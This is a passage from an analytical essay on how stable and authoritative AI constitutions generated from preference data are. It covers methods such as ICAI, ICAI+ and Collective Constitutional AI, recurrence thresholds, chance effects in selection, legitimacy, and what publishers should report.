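6. Choose one wording for each theme, such as the most central, and test the list on held-out cases.

In this invented example, each run produces five principles on five different themes. The last column treats the observed rate as the true one.

| Theme | Runs out of 10 | Kept? | Chance that ten new runs would keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is concise | 10 | Yes | 100% |
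| Admits uncertainty | 9 | Yes | 99% |
| Follows the requested format | 8 | Yes | 88% |
| Gives concrete examples | 7 | Yes | 65% |
| Is polite | 6 | No | 38% |
| Explains its reasoning | 4 | No | 5% |
| Describes images for blind users | 2 | No | 0.1% |
| Four other themes | 1 each | No | Almost 0% |

At these rates, two single runs share 71% of their principles on average. Two lists that each combine ten runs share about 84%, and two that each combine 100 runs share about 92%. The remaining instability is mostly at the cutoff, where "gives concrete examples" and "is polite" could easily swap ranks.

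The result also depends on how finely someone sorts the themes. If "is brief" appears in five runs and "avoids repetition" in four others, both fail as separate themes but pass as one theme with nine runs. Meinshausen and Bühlmann similarly suggest counting how often the procedure selects at least one of a group of related variables.

One full ICAI run costs about $7, and ten runs on half-samples cost about $36 in total, at the average price Clifford and colleagues paid. A cheaper partial check is to take the saved votes from a single run, draw random halves of the pairs, and repeat only the final ranking, which requires no new model calls. This shows which principles are close to the cutoff, but not whether the generator would propose them again.

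Meinshausen and Bühlmann also prove a limit on the expected number of false selections, *V*:

$$E(V)\le\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

Here π is the cutoff, *q* is the average number of items each run selects, and *p* is the number it selects from. With a cutoff of 70% and 100 candidates, the limit is 0.63 for five principles. For 30 principles, the size of Clifford and colleagues' constitutions, the limit is 22.5, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

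Even the smaller figure depends on an assumption that a language model probably violates. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) explains that, in practice, every noise variable must have the same chance of selection. A generator model proposes "is clear and informative" far more readily than "mentions a specific year", whatever the data contain. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids the assumption by limiting how many rarely selected items get through, without saying which items are truly noise. That suits constitutions better, but it guarantees only that the pipeline usually picks the surviving principles.

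### What a threshold discards

Suppose the source material has 200 pairs, and the principle about describing images for blind users applies to 24 of them and is right every time. ICAI scores a principle by subtracting incorrect votes from correct ones, so in a half-sample of 100 pairs, where the principle applies to about 12, it scores about +12. A vague principle that applies to 80 of the 100 pairs and is right on 60% of them scores 48 − 32 = +16. Five principles like that fill the constitution, so the one about blind users rarely gets in. If it applied to only 5% of pairs, ICAI's relevance filter would normally remove it before the ranking.

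Pooling runs makes less common principles more likely to be left out. A principle that appears in 30% of single runs will appear in at least seven of ten runs only about 1% of the time. Choosing the most central candidate in a cluster has a similar effect. If eight candidates are about politeness and two are about respecting religious customs, a random draw keeps a religious principle one time in five, while central selection almost never does.

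Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that their method can miss variables with small effects. That may be acceptable in a gene study if it keeps out noise. But a principle in a constitution can have a small overall effect because it matters only to a few people, even if it matters greatly to them, so dropping it is a decision about whose preferences count.

The scoring rule that Bell and colleagues use for contextual principles helps. It adds nine to the number of relevant cases, so the principle about blind users scores 12/21 = 0.57 and the vague one 48/89 = 0.54, which reverses their order. The designer can also run the whole procedure separately for each group of people and apply the threshold within each group, but this requires knowing who belongs to which group and having enough data from each. At the least, the designer can publish the themes that fell below the cutoff, with their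 recurrence rates, so that people can argue for restoring them.

### Filtering and rewriting

ICAI+, Clifford and colleagues' refined method, tries to improve the quality of individual principles. It sets aside 100 labelled pairs, and the annotator tests each candidate on them one pair at a time. In most of their set-ups, the program drops a candidate if it applies to fewer than 2% of pairs once at least 50 have been tested, or if it is right less than 55% of the time once it has more than four votes. If a candidate's accuracy is between 55% and 65%, the generator model rewrites it using examples where the candidate succeeded and failed. The new version goes through the same tests. This continues until 50 principles have passed.

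The rewriting often adds exceptions, as in the ICAI+ principle that responses should include concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". The table compares the two methods' results, averaged over three datasets and six models.

| Measure | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge and majority vote make the same decision | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy of the model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
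| Accuracy of majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Two annotator models favour the same answer | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| Two annotator models agree on whether a principle applies | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Share of training pairs to which a selected principle applies | 14% | 51% |

The gain in agreement between executors looks real. Each figure in the top row has a margin of error of about four points, but agreement rose for all ten pairs of executors that Clifford and colleagues compared. The 0.8-point gain between annotator models is too small to count as an improvement.

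The fall in agreement about relevance is probably misleading. Chance agreement is about 76% when principles apply to 14% of cases, but only about 50% when they apply to half. So 80.9% may be the better result after adjusting for chance, though this rough adjustment ignores differences between principles.

Clifford and colleagues didn't test whether two runs of ICAI+ produce the same principles, and the method could make their content more or less stable. The filter removes many narrow candidates that another run would be unlikely to repeat. But it can drop good candidates on very little evidence. A principle that is right 65% of the time in the long run has a 24% chance of getting at most two of its first five votes right, which is enough to eliminate it. Rewriting adds another call to the generator, and two runs may attach different exceptions to the same idea.

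ICAI+ needs about 7,000 model calls per run to find and annotate principles, compared with 10,100 for ICAI, but it produces 50 principles to choose from instead of 100.

### Several models, debate and human review

Pooling candidates from several generator models should make the result depend less on any one model's habits, but nobody appears to have measured whether it makes constitutions more stable. A recurrence threshold can discard a real theme that only one model notices. If three models run four times each, a theme that one model finds every time and the others never find has a recurrence rate of 33%, so a 70% threshold removes it. A theme that each model finds in three of its four runs has a rate of 75% and passes. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models share many general ideas about quality. For example, all six model families in Ricaud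 and Galushko's assembly banned digital slavery, with no preference data to suggest it.

Structured debate, as in Democratic ICAI, also widens the search, because an explanation that a single pass would miss has more chances to come up. Kingslin and colleagues tested the method on two sets of preferences about creative work. It predicted people's choices better on average than the baselines, and language models that compared the constitutions preferred the ones it produced. Kingslin and colleagues call the result a "more coherent and reliable foundation" for model behaviour, but neither finding shows whether a second debate would lead to the same principles.

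The choice of personas also causes variation. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues gave AI debaters different ages, genders, countries, social classes, ideologies and personalities, and had them discuss 131 dilemmas about relationships. The personas affected both the debaters' initial moral positions and the outcomes of the debates. A stability test of a debate pipeline should therefore vary the personas as well as the seed. It will need more computation than a test of ICAI because every run must regenerate the debates.

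Human reviewers can merge duplicates, remove odd principles and choose between wordings. Findeis and colleagues advise users to inspect every constitution before applying it. Whether review makes the final lists more alike has also not been measured, but one result from Bell and colleagues suggests that the review format matters. Most of their participants preferred the grounded constitution when they compared whole lists. When people rated principles one at a time, the two constitutions did not differ significantly in personal preference or on six of seven other dimensions. Reviewers who approve principles one at a time may therefore accept most of what any run produces, leaving the differences between runs in place. Showing them lists from several runs side by side would make those differences visible. Using two separate panels could then show how much the outcome depends on the reviewers,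 but would take more people's time.

### Checking for vagueness and prior views

A pipeline can become more stable by becoming less informative, because vague principles match each other easily. The five headings in Xie and colleagues' final list are very broad, since each favoured one answer over the other in 72% to 98% of test cases. The heading on clarity and structure did so in 98% of cases and was right in 65% of those. Each heading has more specific checks under it, so the list does contain some information, but almost any run could produce headings like these.

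One check is to compare constitutions from unrelated datasets. If they match each other nearly as well as reruns on the same data do, the matches come mostly from general advice. Another check is to test whether generic instructions work equally well. Xie and colleagues report results for both their generated criteria and a hand-written judging prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, which draws on none of their preference pairs. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the hand-written prompt scored 83.2% on RewardBench2, slightly above the generated criteria's 82.3%, but on JudgeBench it scored 71.4% to their 80.9%. Stable scores on RewardBench2 are therefore weak evidence that the pipeline learned anything specific from the preferences, while the JudgeBench result is harder to explain by general advice alone.

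Principles can also recur because the generator model tends to produce them regardless of the source material. Reversing the labels, as Findeis and colleagues did, is a good test for this, since principles that come from the data should reverse too. A stricter test replaces the labels with new random ones for each run. Meinshausen and Bühlmann similarly scrambled every gene in a dataset, and their method then found few or no connections. With a vote like ICAI's, random labels are as likely to count against a principle as for it, so over many runs no principle should pass much more than half the time. A principle that does is passing for reasons unrelated to people's choices.

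Pipelines that read statements or documents have no labels to scramble, but their designers can remove the source material, or replace it with material on another subject, and see which principles still appear. If a principle still appears, its recurrence is not evidence that the pipeline found it in what people said. The principle may still be right, since people often do want the honesty and clarity that a model would produce without the source material.

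## What instability implies for the authority of one generated constitution

Someone who publishes a generated constitution may be claiming that its principles are the reasons behind people's choices in the data, that a developer who follows it is doing what those people want, or only that it is fit to govern a model. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a constitution that predicts people's choices well may be one that none of them would want a model to follow. Instability is a serious problem for the first two claims. It matters less for the third, where the main problem is that test results for one constitution may not hold for the next.

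### Explaining the data

Findeis and colleagues connect the variability of constitutions to the Rashomon effect. The statistician Leo Breiman used this term in 2001 for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Suppose someone compares 20 pairs of answers to medical questions and always picks the one that cites a study, which also happens to be the more formal one. "Cites evidence" and "uses formal language" each reproduce all 20 choices, so which of them the pipeline keeps may depend on chance. More pairs of the same kind won't help. The experimenter would need pairs that separate the two features, such as a casual answer with a citation and a formal one without.

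When reruns produce different constitutions with similar accuracy, accuracy can't show which of them, if any, contains the annotators' reasons. Agreement between runs can't show this either: the constitutions for PRISM's Group A all included a preference for concise answers, but the group may have liked something else about Mistral-7b. Annotators' written reasons help, but Bell and colleagues, who use them, still consider the problem inherent in inferring principles from annotations.

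A harmful principle in a generated constitution is still a good reason to inspect the data. If the principle reproduces many of the annotators' choices, a model trained on the same data could learn it, whether or not any annotator had it in mind.

The absence of a principle from a generated constitution is much weaker evidence than its presence, and Findeis and colleagues warn against taking it to mean that the data is free of the corresponding bias. Principles favouring verbose or redundant answers appeared in three of their six AlpacaEval constitutions, so a single run had about an even chance of missing them. At that rate, five runs would all miss them only 3% of the time.

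Running the pipeline more times won't reveal a bias that it filters out every time. In the bias study by Findeis and colleagues, the principle "uses more formal language" applied to 5.4% of 7,490 PRISM pairs, or about 400, and matched the human choice in 61.9% of those. That result is nearly five standard errors from chance, yet on a large sample ICAI's 10% relevance filter would almost always remove the principle. The filter may also remove social and cultural biases, because they often affect only small subsets of the data.

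Findeis and colleagues also warn that malicious people could pick whichever explanation supports a prejudice, especially about a demographic group. Instability makes this cheap, because a principle that appears in only 5% of runs has a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 45 runs. Those runs would cost about $50 at the $1.10 per run they estimate for their Chatbot Arena experiments. The chosen constitution could still be accurate. The ICAI software displays a warning about misinterpretation with each constitution, but someone who copies the list can leave the warning out.

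### The argument from inherited authority

The claim to represent people faces a different objection, which has four steps:

1. A generated constitution has authority only because it comes from what people said or chose.
2. The same source material can lead to constitutions that differ in ways those people care about.
3. Where the constitutions differ, something other than the source material decides which text gets published, such as the choice of run, prompt, model or cutoff.
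4. On those points, the text has only the authority of whoever made that choice.

The second step limits the argument to differences that matter. Few people would mind whether the published list has "is concise" or "avoids unnecessary words", but some might mind whether it has a principle against moralising. A low overlap score alone doesn't show that the differences matter.

The last step is weaker if nobody picked the run. A developer who runs the pipeline once and publishes the result leaves the unsettled points to chance, which can be fair, as when courts choose jurors by lot. But a fair lottery gives everyone an equal chance, while a generator model makes some principles far more likely than others for reasons that may have nothing to do with the people's views. The developer still chose the model and the prompt.

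Some legal scholars think that existing AI constitutions have no democratic authority. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, observe that these constitutions don't come from a democratic process that would signal people's consent. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, distinguishes transparency from legitimacy because publishing its principles doesn't make a company accountable to the people they affect. A constitution generated from public input seems to avoid this criticism, so it matters how much of the text the public determined.

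### From public votes to principles

The project described in *Collective Constitutional AI* is a good test of the argument, although people rather than a pipeline turned the source material into principles. The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper says 34 per person, but that is the average per submitted statement.) After moderation, 275 statements were left. The researchers used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups, then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of each group who agreed with it:

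$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

A statement supported by 85% of each group scores 0.72. One supported by 99% of one group and 60% of the other scores 0.59, so the formula favours statements that both groups accept.

The votes ranked the statements but didn't determine how many to keep. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the cutoff at 0.723. They matched the number because they expected training to work best with a constitution of familiar length. Still, the length of a document the company had written determined which public statements they included. The researchers acknowledge that the cutoff had no true reference point.

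Sampling error also matters near the cutoff. Even if all the votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have averaged about 139 votes. With that many votes and two groups of equal size, a score near the cutoff would have a standard error of about 0.05. The median score was 0.70, just below the cutoff, so another sample of 1,000 Americans would probably have moved some statements across it.

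The researchers then merged similar statements by hand, partly so that an idea wouldn't get extra weight just because several people had submitted it. They were unsure about this, since keeping duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better. The merging was also incomplete. In Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, at least four of the 75 principles call for truthful or factual answers, while only one mentions people with disabilities. If training draws principles at random, it uses principles about truthfulness at least four times as often as the one about disabilities, a ratio that nobody voted on.

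Finally, the researchers reworded statements as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This changes very little. The merging, the cutoff and the moderation gave them much more room for judgment. They call such choices "researcher degrees of freedom", suggest testing how sensitive the results are to them, and avoid strong claims about the will of the US public.

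The finished public constitution shared roughly half of its concepts with Anthropic's. Abiri points out that this also means 50% divergence, and takes the experiment as evidence that democratic input would produce different principles. But the comparison has no baseline for how much two runs of the same process would differ. If a second team had repeated it with another 1,000 people, the two public constitutions might also have differed substantially. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the difference from Anthropic's constitution came from the public and how much from the process.

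### What the human ratings tested

Bell and colleagues asked people to rate generated constitutions, but included only one from each method. For governing AI in the United States, 40 of 51 participants preferred the grounded constitution, ten preferred the ICAI one and one had no preference. On moral grounding, 43 favored the grounded constitution and two favored the ICAI one, with six ties. In a second survey, 50 people rated individual principles from the same two constitutions.

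These results are strong evidence about the two texts but much weaker evidence about the methods. If the methods were equally good on average but their runs varied, one text would probably still score higher than the other, and more raters would only make the difference look more certain.

There is some reason to expect a similar result from other runs, since half of the grounded constitution comes from a survey about values, while all ten ICAI principles are about things like clarity, detail and polite wording. But factual accuracy was the reason participants gave most often, and one participant singled out the principle against false or harmful information. If a rerun replaced that principle, the margin could shrink. Without recruiting more participants, Bell and colleagues could have generated five constitutions with each method and shown each participant one from each method, chosen at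 random.

Bell and colleagues also recruited the raters separately from the annotators and survey respondents who had supplied the source material. The ratings therefore measure whether other people find the result acceptable, not whether it represents the people it came from.

### Replies to the argument

People can ratify a text whatever its origin. When voters adopt a national constitution in a referendum, its authority comes mainly from their vote, not from how the drafters arrived at each clause. This reply rejects the first step of the argument, and it succeeds if the ratification is real. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes a version in which a public adopts the rules openly, with published reasons and public amendment procedures, and warns that without suitable conditions a constitution is only ceremony. The method Bell and colleagues propose has no ratification procedure.

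A yes-or-no vote on one version still leaves power with whoever chose that version. Suppose 60 of 100 voters would accept constitution A rather than have none, 60 would accept B, and 70 prefer B to A. If only A is on the ballot, A wins. Voters therefore need to see the main alternatives the pipeline produced, or be able to amend the text.

Ratification also covers only the text that people saw. A developer who later reruns the pipeline with a newer model needs a new vote, or at least an agreed procedure for changes. *Living constitutions* treats the question of who may implement changes as part of designing a living constitution. A vote also doesn't remove dissent. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that under the public constitution, principles that most participants chose would govern the model even for users who disagreed with them.

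A defender of generated constitutions could also object that human drafting depends on chance and order too. In Anthropic's project, for example, the first participants saw mostly the 21 example statements the researchers had written, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. Later participants saw different selections because software chose which statements to show them. The researchers doubt that the examples changed the outcome much, but nobody reran the process to check.

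This is a fair objection to anyone who demands perfect stability from a pipeline but not from a committee, but it doesn't show that either text has authority. Human drafters can explain why they chose one wording over another, and other people can argue with them before the text is final. For the comparison to support a generated constitution, the pipeline's developers need to do something similar by giving reasons for the settings and letting people object to the result. Unlike a constitutional convention, they can also repeat the whole process for a few dollars and see what changes, so they have less excuse for not doing so.

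A more limited reply is that the principles that recur across runs may have authority that the others lack. If a principle appears in almost every run, nobody can add or remove it by choosing a run. The argument then applies only to the remaining principles, which the developer could publish as open questions for people to decide.

Repeated runs with one set-up are not enough to give authority to the core of principles that recur. If a principle appears in all 30 runs with one generator model and in none with another, the choice of model still decides whether it is included. The core has to persist through reasonable changes of prompt and model, and tests with reversed labels or without the source material should confirm that it came from the people who provided the input. Even then, it may be too vague to decide much. If "is respectful" appears in every run but the runs differ on whether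 correcting a user's grammar is respectful, the core's authority doesn't extend to that decision. A recurrence threshold can also leave out principles that matter greatly to a minority.

### Stable principles without authority

A principle can recur in every run for reasons that give it no authority. The models in Ricaud and Galushko's simulated debates produced a shared core of provisions even though no public had been consulted. Runs can also share a bias in their source material. In the bias study by Findeis and colleagues, "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 96.9% of the PRISM pairs and matched the human choice in 57.7% of those. In a sample with 500 relevant pairs, such a principle would get more correct than incorrect votes over 99% of the time. It may be a stable description of the choices, but few people would vote for it as a rule for how a model should behave.

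The choice of participants can have the same effect. Anthropic's project admitted only people who said they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The researchers used this filter because people in pilots without it submitted off-topic statements. They cite a March 2023 survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so many people would have had little chance of qualifying. Repeating the process with the same filter could produce very similar constitutions that all leave out the same people.

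### Fitness to govern a model

A constitution can be a good set of rules even if it doesn't explain anyone's choices or represent anyone. A developer could defend it by its effects, however it was produced. For this defense, instability mostly means that the developer has to test the exact version that will be used, because a good result for one run is only weak evidence about the next.

The tests also have to be sensitive to the differences between constitutions. Bell and colleagues trained one model on each of their two constitutions. The models scored 62.4% and 62.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and were also close on a test of social bias. But on 100 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the grounded model's answers and 37% of the ICAI model's. These constitutions came from different methods, so the gap between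 two runs of the same method could be smaller. Still, a developer who compared reruns only on standard benchmarks could miss a difference like this.

Some principles may have no effect because no training prompt involves them. Anthropic trained its public and in-house models on the same prompts, and its 2023 post *Collective Constitutional AI* calls this a likely mistake because some of the public principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. If a rerun omits such a principle, the model may behave the same way, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the principle doesn't matter.

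Even a perfectly stable text leaves room for interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people struggle to interpret natural-language rules consistently and that AI systems may struggle more. Clifford and colleagues therefore want researchers to evaluate a constitution together with the executor that applies it. They also suggest that a person review any case where the decision changes with the annotator or executor, because the principles may be too vague or their order of priority may be unclear. The same check would work for decisions that change from run to run. Instability can thus help improve the constitution, as long as someone measures it before training begins.

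### What a publisher should report

Readers cannot tell from a single generated constitution which principles would reappear in a rerun. The publisher can supply most of this information in a short statement. The entries below are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Source material | 1,200 preference pairs from 300 people, with the criteria for including them |
| Number of runs | 30 complete runs, ten with each of three generator models, with none left out |
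| Recurrence of each principle | "Is concise", 29 of 30; "admits uncertainty", 17 of 30 |
| Model stack | Exact versions of the generator, embedding model, annotator and executor, with their prompts and temperatures |
| How the published version was chosen | The run most similar to the others, by a rule fixed before the first run |
| Changes by people | Two principles merged and one reworded, with the originals attached |

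Researchers should report recurrence as a separate count for each generator model, because a pooled rate can hide a principle that only some models produce. Clifford and colleagues also want them to report the generator, annotator and executor alongside any constitution used for auditing or evaluation.

If a publisher generates several constitutions and releases the one that scores highest, that score will tend to overstate its accuracy. Suppose 20 constitutions would each be right 65% of the time in the long run, and the publisher tests each on its own random sample of 400 cases. The highest score will average about 69.5%, purely by luck. Testing all 20 on the same cases usually reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The publisher should therefore test the chosen constitution again on new cases and report that result.

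Anthropic's 2023 post is a good model for reporting human decisions. It lists the researchers' judgment calls, from recruitment to rewording, and several alternatives they rejected. The researchers also released their data and code. But the list omits how they set the consensus cutoff, which readers could learn only from the paper published the following year. A fixed reporting format would make such an omission easier to notice.

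A US law could plausibly require companies to disclose the number of runs and the versions of the models used to generate a constitution, since these are facts. McMullan and Frazier argue that a law requiring companies to publish their AI constitutions would probably be constitutional, because the government may require purely factual disclosures. They think the government could not force a company to label its constitution "unbiased".
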